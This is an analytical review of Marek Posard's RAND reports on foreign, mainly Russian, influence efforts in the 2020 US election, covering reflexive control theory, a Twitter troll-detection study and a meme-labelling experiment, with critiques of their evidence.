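# Marek Posard's RAND reports on foreign interference in the 2020 US election

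## The first report: how Russia is said to turn disagreement into conflict

Between October 2020 and March 2021, the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit, nonpartisan American research organization, published four reports on foreign attempts to divide American voters through social media. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) paid for the work. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, led it. Most of his research before and alongside the project concerned the armed forces, including unit cohesion, military families, and why people enlist and stay. The series deals mainly with Russia, and with persuasion rather than the hacking of voting machines.

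The worry behind the report dates from the 2016 presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company with links to the Kremlin, had its employees pose online as Americans and join in arguments about the election. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, described the company's campaign as "designed to provoke and amplify political and social discord" (quoted by PolitiFact). American intelligence agencies had already judged in January 2017 that the Russian government also "aspired to help" Donald Trump win by discrediting Hillary Clinton (quoted in the National Academies' *Securing the Vote*, 2018). Sowing discord and backing a candidate are different but compatible aims, and the RAND report emphasizes discord.

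States and counties run American elections, so a state agency had a practical reason to want warning of foreign interference before the next one. Cal OES asked RAND to help it analyze, forecast and reduce foreign threats to local, state and national elections. California had also been a target of Russian internet campaigns, which promoted separatist movements there and in Texas, according to *Understanding Foreign Interference in the Election*, an article in Governing, a magazine for state and local officials.

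Posard, Marta Kepe, Hilary Reininger, James Marrone, Todd Helmus and Jordan Reimer wrote the first report in the series, *From Consensus to Conflict*, a 27-page review of earlier research. It came out in early October 2020, about a month before the vote. In the same month, William Marcellino, Christian Johnson, Posard and Helmus published *Foreign Interference in the 2020 Election*, a search for suspicious accounts in the Twitter conversation about the campaign. Helmus was first author of the next report, also from 2020, on a randomized experiment in which Americans looked at real Russian memes (captioned images made for sharing). Posard, Reininger and Helmus published the last report, *Countering Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections*, on March 29, 2021. It draws on focus groups and interviews and proposes a strategy for officials.

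### Reflexive control

RAND uses the term "information effort" for an organized foreign attempt to influence people through what they read, see and share. To explain what Russia wanted from its information efforts, Posard and his co-authors used a Soviet theory called reflexive control. Vladimir Lefebvre, a psychologist and mathematician who later moved to the West, developed it in the 1960s. Denys Kolesnyk, who has traced the theory's roots, quotes Lefebvre's definition of it as a process in which one adversary "transmits to the other the basis for decision-making".

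Suppose a general wants to keep the enemy off a certain road. Instead of using troops to block it, the general can let the enemy capture a forged map that shows the road is full of mines. The enemy commander studies the map, weighs the options and picks another route without being coerced. For this to work, the general has to know how the enemy reasons, including what the enemy believes about the general, because a map that looks planted would reveal the deception. The method is "reflexive" because each side's thinking includes a picture of the other side's thinking.

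Lefebvre's version is heavily mathematical, but Posard, Marrone and Helmus gave a plain one in a July 2020 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *How you can fight Russia's plans to troll Americans during Campaign 2020*. They mention models from graph theory and abstract algebra, then explain that people live in a world of cooperation or conflict and make decisions by looking at who is a friend, who is an enemy, and how others see them. In a graph of such a world, every line between two people has one of two labels, with no label for someone who agrees with me about taxes but not about immigration. Anyone who can change the labels people put on each other can change what they decide.

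Posard and his coauthors cautiously linked this theory to Russia. They believed it was "in part, the intellectual basis" of current Russian efforts, as Courthouse News quotes them, and said two of its features "seem applicable" to American elections. The first is the assumption that the conflict already exists. Russian operators don't need to persuade Republicans and Democrats that they disagree. They enlarge the existing quarrel until each side sees the other as adversaries rather than fellow citizens with different opinions. The second is that the theory relies on people's habit of reducing complicated matters to pairs, such as racist and antiracist, rich and poor, or American and un-American. Bargaining with someone looks like a betrayal once a person has placed them in the wrong half of such a pair.

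The opinion piece gives the example of two neighbors who agree that their property taxes are too high but disagree about race relations and immigration. Memes about these sensitive subjects then start to appear in their feeds. Russian accounts target both sides, so posts may portray people with the opposite view as racists to one neighbor and as anti-American to the other. Both get angry, and each begins to judge the other by the posts, as one of "them".

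Neither neighbor has changed position on property taxes. But neither suggests a joint complaint to the county, because it would now mean working with someone they consider a racist or believe hates the country. Other people on the street, who like neither set of posts, give up on politics. Posard, Marrone and Helmus call the result political paralysis and describe it as the goal of the interference.

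Nobody in this example has to believe anything false. Helmus similarly said in a February 2021 talk, summarized in NSI's *Analyzing Election Disinformation Efforts by Foreign Actors* (2021), that trolls (fake personas that spread strongly partisan content) use both true and false material, as long as it fits what the audience already thinks. The example is also explicitly hypothetical. It describes how the mechanism is supposed to work, and the caveat "We don't know if these efforts are working" appears in the same piece.

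### Older campaigns and newer tools

Foreign meddling in American politics long predates Lefebvre. In interviews about the report, Posard mentioned George Washington's warnings about it, European interference during the Civil War, and Britain's covert intervention in the 1940 presidential election, which aimed to build support for American entry into the Second World War. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union targeted American social movements as part of its "active measures" program. The KGB placed operatives in newspapers, think tanks, nonprofits, universities and government agencies. According to Courthouse News, this could take years, and the operatives constantly risked discovery.

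These cases do not all support the same theory. Britain in 1940 wanted Americans to take specific action, and a paralyzed United States would have defeated that aim. The history shows that foreign powers interfere, but not that they generally do so to set people against each other.

Posard told Governing that the internet has "reduced the transaction cost" of foreign interference. An operator abroad can write for a narrow group of people, see what they share, and switch topics as events change, without placing anyone inside an American institution. Micro-targeting, the practice of choosing an audience by what it already likes, helps operators get invented content to the people most likely to share it.

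The RAND researchers describe eleven tactics, by the count of the National Press Foundation (2021), which hosted Posard, Helmus and Marcellino for a briefing to journalists. These include writing disinformation to pit particular groups against each other, running social media groups under false pretenses, buying advertisements, amplifying conspiracy stories, stealing and leaking documents, and supporting fringe or secessionist movements. Another is "narrative laundering", which means moving a story made up by a state outlet, step by step, into mainstream news. Operators usually combine several tactics, and the researchers advised journalists not to focus on any single one.

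Russian operators choose their targets opportunistically. Their accounts have tried to infiltrate online groups of both Black Lives Matter supporters and white nationalists, which Posard and his co-authors took as a sign that the operators have little interest in the issues themselves. Posard describes them as putting out a "firehose" of falsehoods to see which ones catch on. Americans then do much of the spreading, by sharing the material or making their own versions of it without knowing where it came from.

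### The advice to officials

Democracy Digest's short notice *'From Consensus to Conflict'* lists the report's recommendations. They are that responses be broad rather than narrow, that officials anticipate which subgroups foreign adversaries are likely to target, and that evidence-based preventive measures be developed for those groups.

Posard added in an email interview with Courthouse News that officials should do this "without publicly shaming these groups or targeting specific individuals". If a state government announced that members of a certain movement were especially easy for Russians to fool, it would insult them and give the Russians a new grievance to post about. Posard also conceded that existing preventive practices needed more evaluation.

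Posard and his coauthors borrowed the tone they recommended for a government response from Lawrence Eagleburger, a career diplomat who became secretary of state. His approach to Soviet propaganda was to neither ignore it nor become obsessed with it. Answering a specific meme can spread it further. Posard preferred that officials talk about shared interests and use social media and public service announcements to point to cases where groups with different views had found consensus.

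Posard told Governing that local government is "a key driver" when people look for agreement on public questions. He said that when he wants to get governors or senior intelligence people "really fired up", he asks about issues in their own city or town. The property taxes in the neighbors example are one such issue. Two people can vote for different presidents and still want the same thing from the county. A campaign that turns every question into a national one keeps them from agreeing where they could have.

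Paul Barrett of New York University, who had written a 2019 report on disinformation and the coming election, liked the idea of promoting consensus but doubted that it would succeed. He told Governing that American society was growing more polarized, and he partly blamed President Trump's "divide-and-conquer strategy". A county's announcement about common ground would have to compete with that. The later reports in the series examined labels for Russian content, a media literacy video and an official warning, but did not test messages about common ground.

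Two of the recommendations are also in tension. Posard's main lesson from the research was that any group could be a target, and that the most promising division to exploit keeps changing. If so, a list of likely targets will be either very long or soon out of date. A general warning to everyone avoids this problem but provides no tailored protection.

### A theory for commanders

Reflexive control had been connected to Russian trolling before 2020. *Old Tactics, New Tools*, a 2017 staff review of Russian influence operations by the House Science Committee Democrats, has a section on the theory. Evidence for the connection is harder to find than claims that it exists. *Reflexive Control and Cognitive Vulnerability in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, a study in the Journal of Information Warfare, starts from the observation that analysts and officials have asserted that Russia used the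 technique in 2016, with little discussion of how it acted on the minds of the American public.

Posard and his co-authors connect the theory to the online campaigns because the two appear to share certain features. A planning memo from the Internet Research Agency that invoked Lefebvre, or testimony from someone who trained its staff, would be much stronger evidence. They qualify their claim with "in part" and "seem applicable," and a resemblance couldn't support a much stronger one.

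It is also easy to find a resemblance between a Russian campaign and reflexive control, because the term has so many versions that any campaign would probably fit one. Kolesnyk writes that Lefebvre's theory was at first for military use only. Thomas (2004) names nine leading theorists, five civilian and four military, and says there were many others. De Goeij (2023), in *Reflexive Control*, reviews the differing interpretations and describes the idea in terms close to game theory, as a way to change the other side's perception of what it stands to gain. Martínez Pontijas (2020), in an essay also called *Reflexive Control*, argues that it is much more than Russian-style disinformation. *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations* says that Russian planners generally think the method applies to a wide variety of situations.

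The older military versions of the theory are stricter and fit social media less well. *The Cyber Bear*, part of a book on Russian information operations, explains that Soviet strategists sought specific ends, and ideally wanted to interfere with an enemy commander's decisions. A commander is one person with a known choice to make, whereas the American public is many millions of people, and the "decision" described in the RAND report is mostly a refusal to compromise, to cooperate and, in the end, to vote. If that counts as a decision, then almost any worsening of public life counts as a success for the controller, and the theory loses the precision that made it interesting.

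The firehose approach is also hard to reconcile with Lefebvre's theory, in which a controller succeeds by modeling how the opponent thinks. Someone who puts out everything and keeps what works doesn't need such a model. Four years after the report, Caroline Orr Bueno, a researcher at the University of Maryland, described Russian practice this way, telling New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) that Russia tends to "throw the kitchen sink at things and see what works".

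A defender of the theory could reply that controllers can now use data to model an audience. A chapter in *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* describes how they might use social media data to build detailed profiles of how an audience thinks, imitate its reasoning, and then micro-target it. Two-sided memes alone are consistent with both reflexive control and trial and error, but if investigators found Russian operators using this method, reflexive control would explain something that trial and error does not.

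### Russian discord and the domestic kind

Most of the press accepted the report's claims. Democracy Digest summarized it, and RAND's own newsletter listed it among the organization's trending reports on October 8, 2020. Governing was unusual in calling an outside expert. The Courthouse News reporter opened by asking whether America's divisions were "of our own making" or the design of a clever adversary, and described the RAND researchers as digging through data to find out. The report was instead a review of existing research, which can show what Russia tried to do, and perhaps why, but not how much of the blame for polarization belongs to Russians and how much to Americans.

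Governing's article shows how easily foreign influence can be confused with domestic disagreement. Its author grants that nobody can fully trace the origins or spread of foreign efforts, then cites a poll as an example of the division around the election, in which 43 percent of Republicans called mail-in voting a "major problem" and 47 percent of Democrats said it was no problem at all. One would expect that gap when a sitting president spends months attacking mail-in voting, whether or not foreign actors were involved.

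It may be impossible to tell Russian amplification from ordinary partisanship in a single post, since both can use the same words and pictures and differ only in who sent them. Posard, Reininger and Helmus came close to saying so at the end of the series, when they wrote that Russian efforts "are recycling U.S. partisanship at scale". Most of the people they interviewed had mistaken the Russian material for American.

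The operation as a whole doesn't take a side, at least not one that either audience would recognize, because the same organization runs accounts for Black Lives Matter and accounts for white nationalists. This is the report's best evidence for its reading. It rules out sincere partisanship but not other motives, including bureaucratic ones. Michael Mazarr and colleagues had studied Russian and Chinese campaigns in RAND's *Hostile Social Manipulation by Russia and China* (2019). According to a summary by OODA Loop, a security news site, they think Russia most likely watches the outputs of its efforts rather than the outcomes. Staff who have to produce a certain number of posts will write whatever gets a response, and in American politics angry posts on both sides do, so the result would look much like a strategy of division.

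Another possible motive is to help a candidate. Content aimed at both sides can do this if it excites one party's voters and discourages the other's. Hacking and leaking, one of the tactics RAND lists, hurt the Democrats in 2016. In August 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that Russia was working primarily to denigrate Joe Biden, though some government analysts objected to how officials had presented the intelligence on foreign interference that summer. Marcellino and his co-authors inferred a preference for Trump from the suspicious Twitter activity they found. Yet in the February 2021 talk that NSI summarizes, Posard still maintained that Russia's ultimate goal was to paralyze the American election system, not to help one candidate win.

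These positions are compatible if Russia supports a candidate as a means of causing paralysis. But the theory then fits content for both sides, content for one side, and any mixture of the two, so it can be tested only if some other finding could count against it. One such finding would be that operators dropped a quarrel when it stopped helping their preferred candidate, since a strategy of division gives them no reason to drop a quarrel that still divides people. Another would be internal records showing that managers judged the work only by its effect on one candidate's chances.

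Those findings would bear on what Russia intended, but not on whether the method works. Testing that requires comparing people who saw the content with similar people who did not, using some measure of hostility toward the other party or willingness to compromise with it. Rising polarization is not sufficient evidence, because it has many domestic causes. Votes are also a poor measure. Studies of past foreign campaigns have found no evidence that they sway elections, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported in 2024, and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described Russian output that year as "high volume and low impact". This weakens any claim that trolls decide presidential elections. It weakens the claim about consensus less, since Orr Bueno argued in the same report that influence operations are long-term efforts that use elections as only one of their opportunities. But an effect that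 is slow, diffuse and mixed in with domestic politics may never be measurable, and *From Consensus to Conflict* offers no measurement of it.

Their advice depends less on the theory than one might expect. Mazarr and colleagues had already found in 2019 that social manipulation works only as well as a society's own weaknesses allow. Wilde (2024), reviewing the response to foreign propaganda online, recommends focusing more on the home country. A county that helps its residents act together on property taxes gives foreign trolls fewer weaknesses to exploit. The residents would still have lower taxes even if Lefebvre had nothing to do with the trolls, or if the trolls never changed anyone's mind.

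## The second report: searching Twitter for suspicious accounts

In *Foreign Interference in the 2020 Election*, Marcellino, Johnson and colleagues searched Twitter while the campaign was still under way to find out whether Russian accounts were active in it, hoping to give a warning before the vote. They chose Twitter because its data were easier to get than Facebook's, and because replies and retweets show who interacts with whom.

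### From 2.2 million tweets to 130 accounts

The researchers collected tweets from January 1 to May 6, 2020 that contained either a phrase such as "US presidential election" or the phrase "2020 election" together with the name of Trump, Biden, Sanders or Warren. This gave them 2.2 million tweets from 630,391 accounts. Nearly 600,000 of those accounts had fewer than ten tweets in the sample.

Next they sorted the accounts into communities. Their software linked two accounts whenever one mentioned the other, counting a retweet as a mention, and an algorithm then looked for groups whose members interacted mostly with each other. The algorithm did not label the groups, so analysts named them by reading their tweets and listing the words each group used unusually often. They labeled 11 communities, from Pro-Biden, with 159,576 accounts, down to Pro-Buttigieg, with 1,889.

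To find trolls within these communities, the researchers trained a classifier on about 800 accounts that Russia had run around the 2016 election, along with genuine partisan accounts from the same period. They first removed links, usernames and retweet markers because the two sets of tweets came in different formats, and the classifier could have learned to recognize the format instead of the trolls.

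The researchers tried several combinations of three kinds of clues. The first was the meaning of the words, which a small language model turned into a list of 768 numbers. The second was style, or "stance", scored on 110 measures of rhetorical habit. The third was metadata: an account's retweets, followers, and "friends", Twitter's word for the accounts a user follows. The classifier used these clues to score how closely each account resembled the 2016 trolls.

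Finally, the researchers looked up 130 of the highest-scoring accounts by hand. They checked whether an account wrote anything original, whether it ever mentioned family or hobbies, whether it took breaks to sleep, and how extreme its politics were. Two appeared to belong to real people, and the other 128 looked like trolls.

### Why the researchers dropped their best model

The best model used both the meaning and the style of the text, and the main text of the report gives its performance as 97 percent. This figure is a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.97, not the share of accounts classified correctly. The coefficient measures agreement between predicted and true labels, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. It suits this case because trolls are rare, so a model could be right most of the time by never flagging anyone. On about 70,000 text samples held back for testing,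 the model wrongly flagged 214 samples and missed 52 troll samples.

The model failed to carry over to 2020. The researchers had every tweet from the 2016 trolls, including the dull ones, but only election tweets from the 2020 accounts, and ordinary people are at their most partisan when they tweet about the election. The model labeled 47 percent of the 2020 accounts as trolls, compared with 54 percent for a model using only style and 26 percent for one using only meaning.

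Marcellino and colleagues therefore switched to a model that combined meaning with metadata. It labeled about 10 percent of the 2020 accounts as trolls, and its scores had a similar spread in both periods, which they took as a sign that it generalized best. They describe its performance in the main text as "slightly lower", but its coefficient on the test samples was 0.58. It correctly flagged 3,678 of the 4,014 troll samples but also flagged 4,898 genuine ones, so more than half of the samples it flagged were genuine.

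False alarms would be an even bigger problem if trolls were rarer in 2020 than in the test data, where they made up almost 6 percent of samples. If 1 in 100 accounts were a troll, the same error rates would produce about 900 correct alarms and 7,300 false ones in a group of 100,000 accounts. The researchers knew about this weakness. They compared their models to an "overvigilant detective" of limited use for judging individuals, and they relied on rankings instead of the troll-or-not label. Ranking helps more at the very top of the list than further down, where most of the report's percentages come from.

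### Turning the percentages into accounts

While inspecting high-scoring accounts, the researchers noticed that many had enormous networks but got hardly any replies or likes. Twitter generally didn't let users follow more than 5,000 accounts unless they had a similarly large number of followers, and these accounts were near or past that limit. The researchers called them superconnectors, which they defined as accounts that followed more than 4,500 others and had fewer than 1.2 followers for every account they followed.

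The report gives the share of both kinds of account in each community. The shares for the two communities that matter most to its argument are as follows.

| | Pro-Trump | Pro-Biden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 87,712 | 159,576 |
| High troll scores | 7,105 (8.10%) | 6,383 (4.00%) |
| Expected at 5% | 4,386 | 7,979 |
| Superconnectors | 18,639 (21.25%) | 17,490 (10.96%) |
| Expected at 2.5% | 2,193 | 3,989 |

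The baseline is 5 percent because a "high" troll score is defined as one above the 95th percentile, so about 5 percent of all accounts have one however many trolls there are. The same method would have given tens of thousands of accounts high scores even if Russia had stayed off Twitter completely. The Pro-Trump community's 7,105 high-scoring accounts are therefore not necessarily trolls, though there are about 2,700 more of them than if high-scoring accounts had been spread evenly across communities.

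The researchers measured the 2.5 percent baseline from 90,720 accounts that tweeted about baseball, movies and games, 2.44 percent of which were superconnectors. The Pro-Trump community had eight and a half times the baseline rate and the Pro-Biden community more than four times. All 11 communities exceeded the baseline, so people who tweet about elections probably follow more accounts than people who tweet about baseball. But that difference cannot explain why the rate was 21 percent among Trump's supporters and 3 percent among Elizabeth Warren's.

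The Pro-Biden community had fewer accounts with high troll scores than it would have if such accounts were spread evenly across the 11 communities, and it ranked sixth. RAND's press release for the report, *Coordinated Efforts on Twitter to Interfere in the U.S. Presidential Election* (2020), lists it among the communities with the highest concentrations of both trolls and superconnectors, but this is correct only for superconnectors. The case that someone was targeting the left with trolls rests instead on a smaller community that was discussing Trump's impeachment under the hashtag #russiacollusion, where 6 percent of accounts had high troll scores.

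The researchers could not confirm these totals by inspecting accounts by hand. The 11 communities contained about 20,000 accounts with high troll scores, and the researchers looked at 130 of the most extreme. They also had no way to confirm who ran an account, so they judged it by habits such as constant retweeting and an absence of personal content, which some real people share. The report's appendix is more cautious than its main text. It mentions "a significant number of false positives" and concludes only that "at least some of the accounts we examined might have been inauthentic". One account in the appendix is hard to explain as a hobby, because it posted or retweeted 2,846 times in a week of April, about once every four minutes, and then stopped for good on April 27.

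### Inferring coordination from a hashtag

To argue that the suspicious accounts were working together, the researchers looked at how hashtags spread. One of their two main examples is #berniewon, which appeared in late February 2020, shortly after the Associated Press declared Bernie Sanders the winner of the Nevada caucuses.

Marcellino and colleagues listed the 234 hashtags whose use had risen fastest and counted how many of them each account had used. Most accounts that tweeted #caucusforbernie, an earlier hashtag from the Iowa caucuses, had used about ten or more others from the list, as keen supporters would. #berniewon came mostly from accounts that used no other hashtag on the list between January and May. Many of these accounts also had high troll scores, but few of the #caucusforbernie accounts did. They suggest that trolls who rarely used hashtags pushed #berniewon to present Sanders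 as the winner before officials finished counting.

The way they collected the data could have produced this odd pattern. An account with one tweet in the sample will often show only one hashtag, whatever else it posted that week. If a popular tweet contained both #berniewon and one of the search phrases, everyone who retweeted it would enter the data with that hashtag, and many would have nothing else there. That would produce a sudden burst of single-hashtag accounts without anyone organizing it. Counting the original tweets behind the burst would help distinguish this explanation from an organized campaign, but the report does not give that count. Sanders had also won, so his supporters had an obvious reason to tweet #berniewon.

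The other example is #buttigeig, a misspelling of Pete Buttigieg's name attached to a tweet about conspiracy theories involving Hunter Biden. Superconnectors made up an unusually large share of the accounts that spread it. The researchers compare it with #yanggang, which ordinary accounts spread. But #buttigeig circulated mainly in the Pro-Trump community and #yanggang in the Pro-Biden one, where superconnectors were half as common. The shared misspelling is weak evidence of a plan, because a retweet copies the spelling of the original.

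### Partisans who follow one another in bulk

The researchers did not consider a domestic explanation for superconnectors. In *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter*, Torres-Lugo, Yang and Menczer (2020) studied a practice among Trump's supporters called the follow train. A "conductor" posts a picture and a long list of like-minded accounts, the "riders". Readers follow everyone on the list, and the riders follow back. Among heavily promoted riders, the median increase in new followers per day was sixfold.

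The trains exist partly to get around Twitter's limit on following. A user who wants to follow more than 5,000 accounts needs roughly as many followers, which riders gain by following each other. The riders' ratio of friends to followers clustered tightly around one. A rider who keeps joining trains will therefore end up with more than 4,500 friends and about as many followers, and so fit the RAND team's definition.

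Follow trains would also explain the clustering. Marcellino and colleagues considered whether political talk might simply attract well-connected people, but rejected the idea because the excess was concentrated in three communities. Bulk following, however, spreads through some political circles and not others. Torres-Lugo and colleagues collected their train network in February 2020, in the middle of the RAND team's sampling period, and also found a separate anti-Trump train network that they left for later work.

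It is not known how many of the 18,639 Pro-Trump superconnectors were riding trains. The train study covered 8,308 accounts, starting from a single conductor and ignoring the less popular trains, and not all of those accounts would have had more than 4,500 friends. The trains broke Twitter's rules, and an automated detection tool rated 39 percent of conductors as bot-like, compared with 12 percent of riders and 5 percent of other Trump supporters. Foreign operators could also have joined, since people on a train follow strangers without checking who they are. But most riders looked like real people, and the study contains no evidence of foreign involvement.

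### "Likely foreign"

The press release announced that the efforts "Are Likely Foreign", but conceded that the researchers could not attribute them to a specific actor. The accounts are linked to Russia because they pushed divisive material on both sides, as the theory of reflexive control predicts, and wrote like the trolls of 2016. But the classifier ranks accounts by their resemblance to Russian trolls, so the top accounts will resemble them no matter who runs them. Since the 2016 trolls were imitating American partisans, a real American who retweets angry politics all day could also rank highly.

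Marcellino and colleagues acknowledge that no single part of their analysis shows a coordinated foreign effort. They base their case on several findings that support the same conclusion, which is most convincing when the findings are independent. But the classifier's inputs included numbers of friends and followers, and the same two numbers define a superconnector, which could explain some of the overlap between trolls and superconnectors. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because most of the top-rated troll accounts had modest networks, and the researchers report that their other models led to almost identical conclusions.

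To infer that the effort favored Trump, the researchers also assume that troll-like accounts in the Pro-Biden community, which criticized Biden or praised Sanders, were only pretending to support Sanders. But sincere Sanders supporters were doing the same during the contested primary.

Twitter could have settled much of this by checking where the accounts logged in from. The researchers hoped platforms would respond to their findings, but neither Twitter nor any outside group appears to have published a check of the accounts.

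### What the intelligence agencies found

Five months after the report came out, the National Intelligence Council published the US government's own account of the election, *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021). It distinguishes "interference" from "influence", which the RAND report does not. Interference means targeting the technical side of an election, such as registration or vote counting, and the intelligence agencies had no indication that any foreign actor had tried to alter those processes in 2020. Influence covers everything intended to affect candidates, voters or the political process, so by these definitions the RAND team was looking for influence.

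The agencies had high confidence that Vladimir Putin authorized influence operations to damage Biden, support Trump, undermine trust in the election and deepen American divisions. They also judged that Iran ran a covert campaign against Trump, and that China considered trying to change the outcome but did not. The national intelligence officer for cyber disagreed with the judgment about China.

Some details fit the Twitter report. During the primaries, Russia's online operators backed candidates in both parties whom Moscow saw as outsiders, and later claimed that fraud had helped "establishment" candidates. The hashtag #berniewon would have suited that plan. The company formerly known as the Internet Research Agency was still operating, and had set up short-lived troll farms in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria whose staff did not know whom they were working for. This makes it more plausible that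 some of the accounts in the Twitter data were Russian, but it does not identify any of them. The National Intelligence Council published no estimate of how many accounts Russia ran or how many people saw them, and it declined to assess whether any of this affected the result.

The argument about China reopened in July 2026, when the Trump administration declassified more records. The records showed that the agencies disagreed sharply over how to assess and report China's alleged efforts, according to IANS's *US spy agencies split over China election intel* (2026). DiMolfetta reported in *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims* (2026) that the records added detail about China's collection of American voter data but did not change the agencies' rejection of the president's claims about 2020. ABC News pointed out in *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026)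 that the documents describe election systems as difficult to manipulate.

### How many people the networks reached

Only the platforms have the data needed to measure an audience. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shared some of this data with Appel, Kim and colleagues for *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026). They counted the adult American users who had a post from a deceptive network on their screens between June 26, 2020 and February 15, 2021. They call a network deceptive if it coordinated its activity and misled people about who was behind it, whether or not its posts were true.

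Meta had caught 49 such networks, 13 with political aims and 36 that used politics to make money. Together they reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15 percent of active adults on the platform. Three networks accounted for most of that audience. The largest reached 13.4 million people and belonged to Rally Forge, a US marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA. A network in Kosovo reached about 10.5 million with a hijacked comedy page and six fake accounts.

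The Russian networks were tiny by comparison. The study's chart of reach by network gives these figures for the five with political aims:

| Russian network | Users reached |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic Culture (Russian intelligence) | 29,738 |
| PeaceData (Internet Research Agency) | 15,497 |
| Fazze | 5,349 |
| Russian military | 1,986 |
| United World International (Internet Research Agency) | 1,817 |

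Their combined audience was at most about 54,000, less than half a percent of Rally Forge's. A Chinese network reached 136,487. These figures exclude a financially motivated Russian operation that Meta also caught.

Rally Forge reached most of its audience through reshares. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million users, while reshares by people outside the network reached 13 million. Across all the networks, fewer than 6 percent of the Facebook users who saw the content reshared it. Among survey participants who saw any of this material in the weeks before the election, it made up an average of only 0.3 percent of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Appel and colleagues could not determine from their data whether seeing it changed anyone's attitudes.

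Rally Forge's American operators ran fake accounts that posed as ordinary Americans of varied backgrounds and posted political messages on instruction. So even if the RAND team had proved that the suspicious accounts in its Twitter report were fake and coordinated, it would still have needed evidence that they were foreign.

However, these figures can't refute the Twitter report, because they cover different platforms and begin seven weeks after the RAND team's data end. They include only networks that Meta caught, and they rely on Meta's attribution of who was behind them. Meta also had not kept all the data. The figures leave out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. Russia may have done better on Twitter, or in networks that nobody found.

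A search for fake accounts also misses what the National Intelligence Council regarded as Russia's main effort in 2020, which was to spread corruption allegations about Biden and Ukraine through people with ties to Russian intelligence. These people met Americans close to the Trump administration, courted well-known journalists and helped make a documentary that an American television network broadcast in late January.

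## The third report: an experiment with real Russian memes

*Russian Propaganda Hits Its Mark*, by Todd Helmus, James Marrone, Posard and Danielle Schlang, came out in mid-October 2020, less than three weeks before the election. It reports a randomized controlled trial in which more than 1,500 Facebook users looked at memes that Russia had used around the 2016 election. The trial tested how Americans reacted to the memes, and whether a source label or a short media literacy video would make the memes less appealing.

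### How the experiment worked

The memes were left-leaning, right-leaning or "pro-U.S.". Some of the Internet Research Agency's output was positive, even though its campaign aimed to divide Americans. For example, it celebrated soldiers and police officers for conservative audiences and Black history for Black audiences. Such posts can attract followers who will later see angrier material.

A control group saw the memes with no information about where they came from. Three other groups received an intervention, and there were two types. One was a label revealing that the meme came from Russia. The other was media literacy material, including a video on how to judge online content. It took less than two minutes and drew on Learn to Discern, a training approach developed by IREX (2020), an education nonprofit and RAND's partner in the study.

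The researchers recorded participants' emotional reactions to the memes and asked whether they would "like" or share them, but did not track what they did on their own Facebook pages.

Helmus and his co-authors also sorted participants into five audience groups, mainly by news habits. The two most partisan groups matter most to the results. The Partisan Left lean left and read the New York Times, while the Partisan Right lean right and get their news from Fox News or far-right outlets.

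Participants were randomly assigned to see a label or not, so a difference in likes between the labeled group and the control group is good evidence of the label's effect. Differences between left-wing and right-wing participants may have causes other than politics, because political views can't be randomly assigned.

### What the label and the video changed

In the control group, reactions split along party lines. The Partisan Left and Partisan Right had the strongest reactions, each favoring memes that matched its own politics. People who felt strongly positive about a meme were also more likely to say they would like and share it. The interventions had these effects:

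| Participants | Intervention | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole sample | Source label | Fewer positive reactions to memes that matched a participant's politics; fewer likes for pro-US memes |
| Partisan Left | Source label | Weaker reactions to left-leaning memes, and fewer likes |
| Partisan Right | Source label | Weaker reactions to right-leaning memes, and fewer likes |
| Partisan Right | Media literacy video | Fewer likes for pro-US and right-leaning memes |

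In the whole sample, no other effect on liking or sharing was statistically significant. Three treatment groups, three kinds of memes and two outcomes made 18 possible effects. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result among 18, and the researchers found one. The label's effect on emotions points in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely. But the evidence for labels comes mostly from the two partisan groups.

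Those groups were small. If the participants were spread evenly over four experimental groups and five audiences, each combination would contain about 75 people. If half the people in one combination liked a certain meme, a comparison with another combination would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The real margins were probably narrower because participants rated more than one meme, but estimates from small groups are imprecise, and those that reach statistical significance tend to be too large.

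It also matters whether the researchers chose the groups before or after seeing the responses. News habits are a sensible basis for sorting people, but 1,500 people can be divided into five audiences in many ways, and some divisions will show stronger effects than others. A plan written before the data came in would rule out choosing the groups based on their results. There is no mention of such a plan in RAND's published findings.

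A label can also do more among partisans simply because more of them would like the meme without it. If 60 percent of a group would like a meme, a label can cause a much larger drop than if only 10 percent would. Helmus made a similar point to reporters, saying that "a big reaction also means a lot of room for improvement" (quoted by ScienceAlert, a science news site). Partisans may therefore be no more open to correction than anyone else.

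### Stronger versions of the findings

Most accounts of the experiment overstated how broadly its results applied. RAND's own newsletter said that Facebook users are less apt to like a post if they learn it is part of a foreign campaign. In the whole sample, this was true only of pro-US memes. The newsletter also said partisans were the most likely to "change their minds" about a meme, though the researchers compared participants who knew the source with others who did not.

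The coverage was least accurate about sharing. An Indian newspaper used the headline *US FB users spread Russian propaganda less when source revealed*, and ScienceAlert wrote that participants were less likely to like or share a labeled post, but the label had no significant effect on sharing in the whole sample. ScienceAlert also called the New York Times readers "hard-left", which is not how RAND described them. It did report that the video had no effect on left-leaning users, which is easy to miss in IREX's account.

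Helmus went beyond the experiment's findings in his February 2021 talk. According to SMA (2021), the Pentagon research program that hosted it, he said that Americans of any political affiliation reacted negatively after learning that information came from Russia. The experiment showed fewer positive reactions to memes that matched people's politics, which does not mean that people reacted negatively.

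IREX reported that watching less than two minutes of media literacy material made partisans on both sides 8 to 17 percent less likely to "like" a Russian meme. It added that such a reduction "could prove critical in a close election".

RAND's findings do not support this as a statement about the video. RAND found that the video reduced likes only in the Partisan Right, and only for pro-US and right-leaning memes. It had no significant effect on likes for left-leaning memes. In the Partisan Left, the source label reduced likes. The range probably combines the effects of the label and the video. If it describes the video alone, it must include a change in the Partisan Left that was too uncertain for the researchers to count as a finding.

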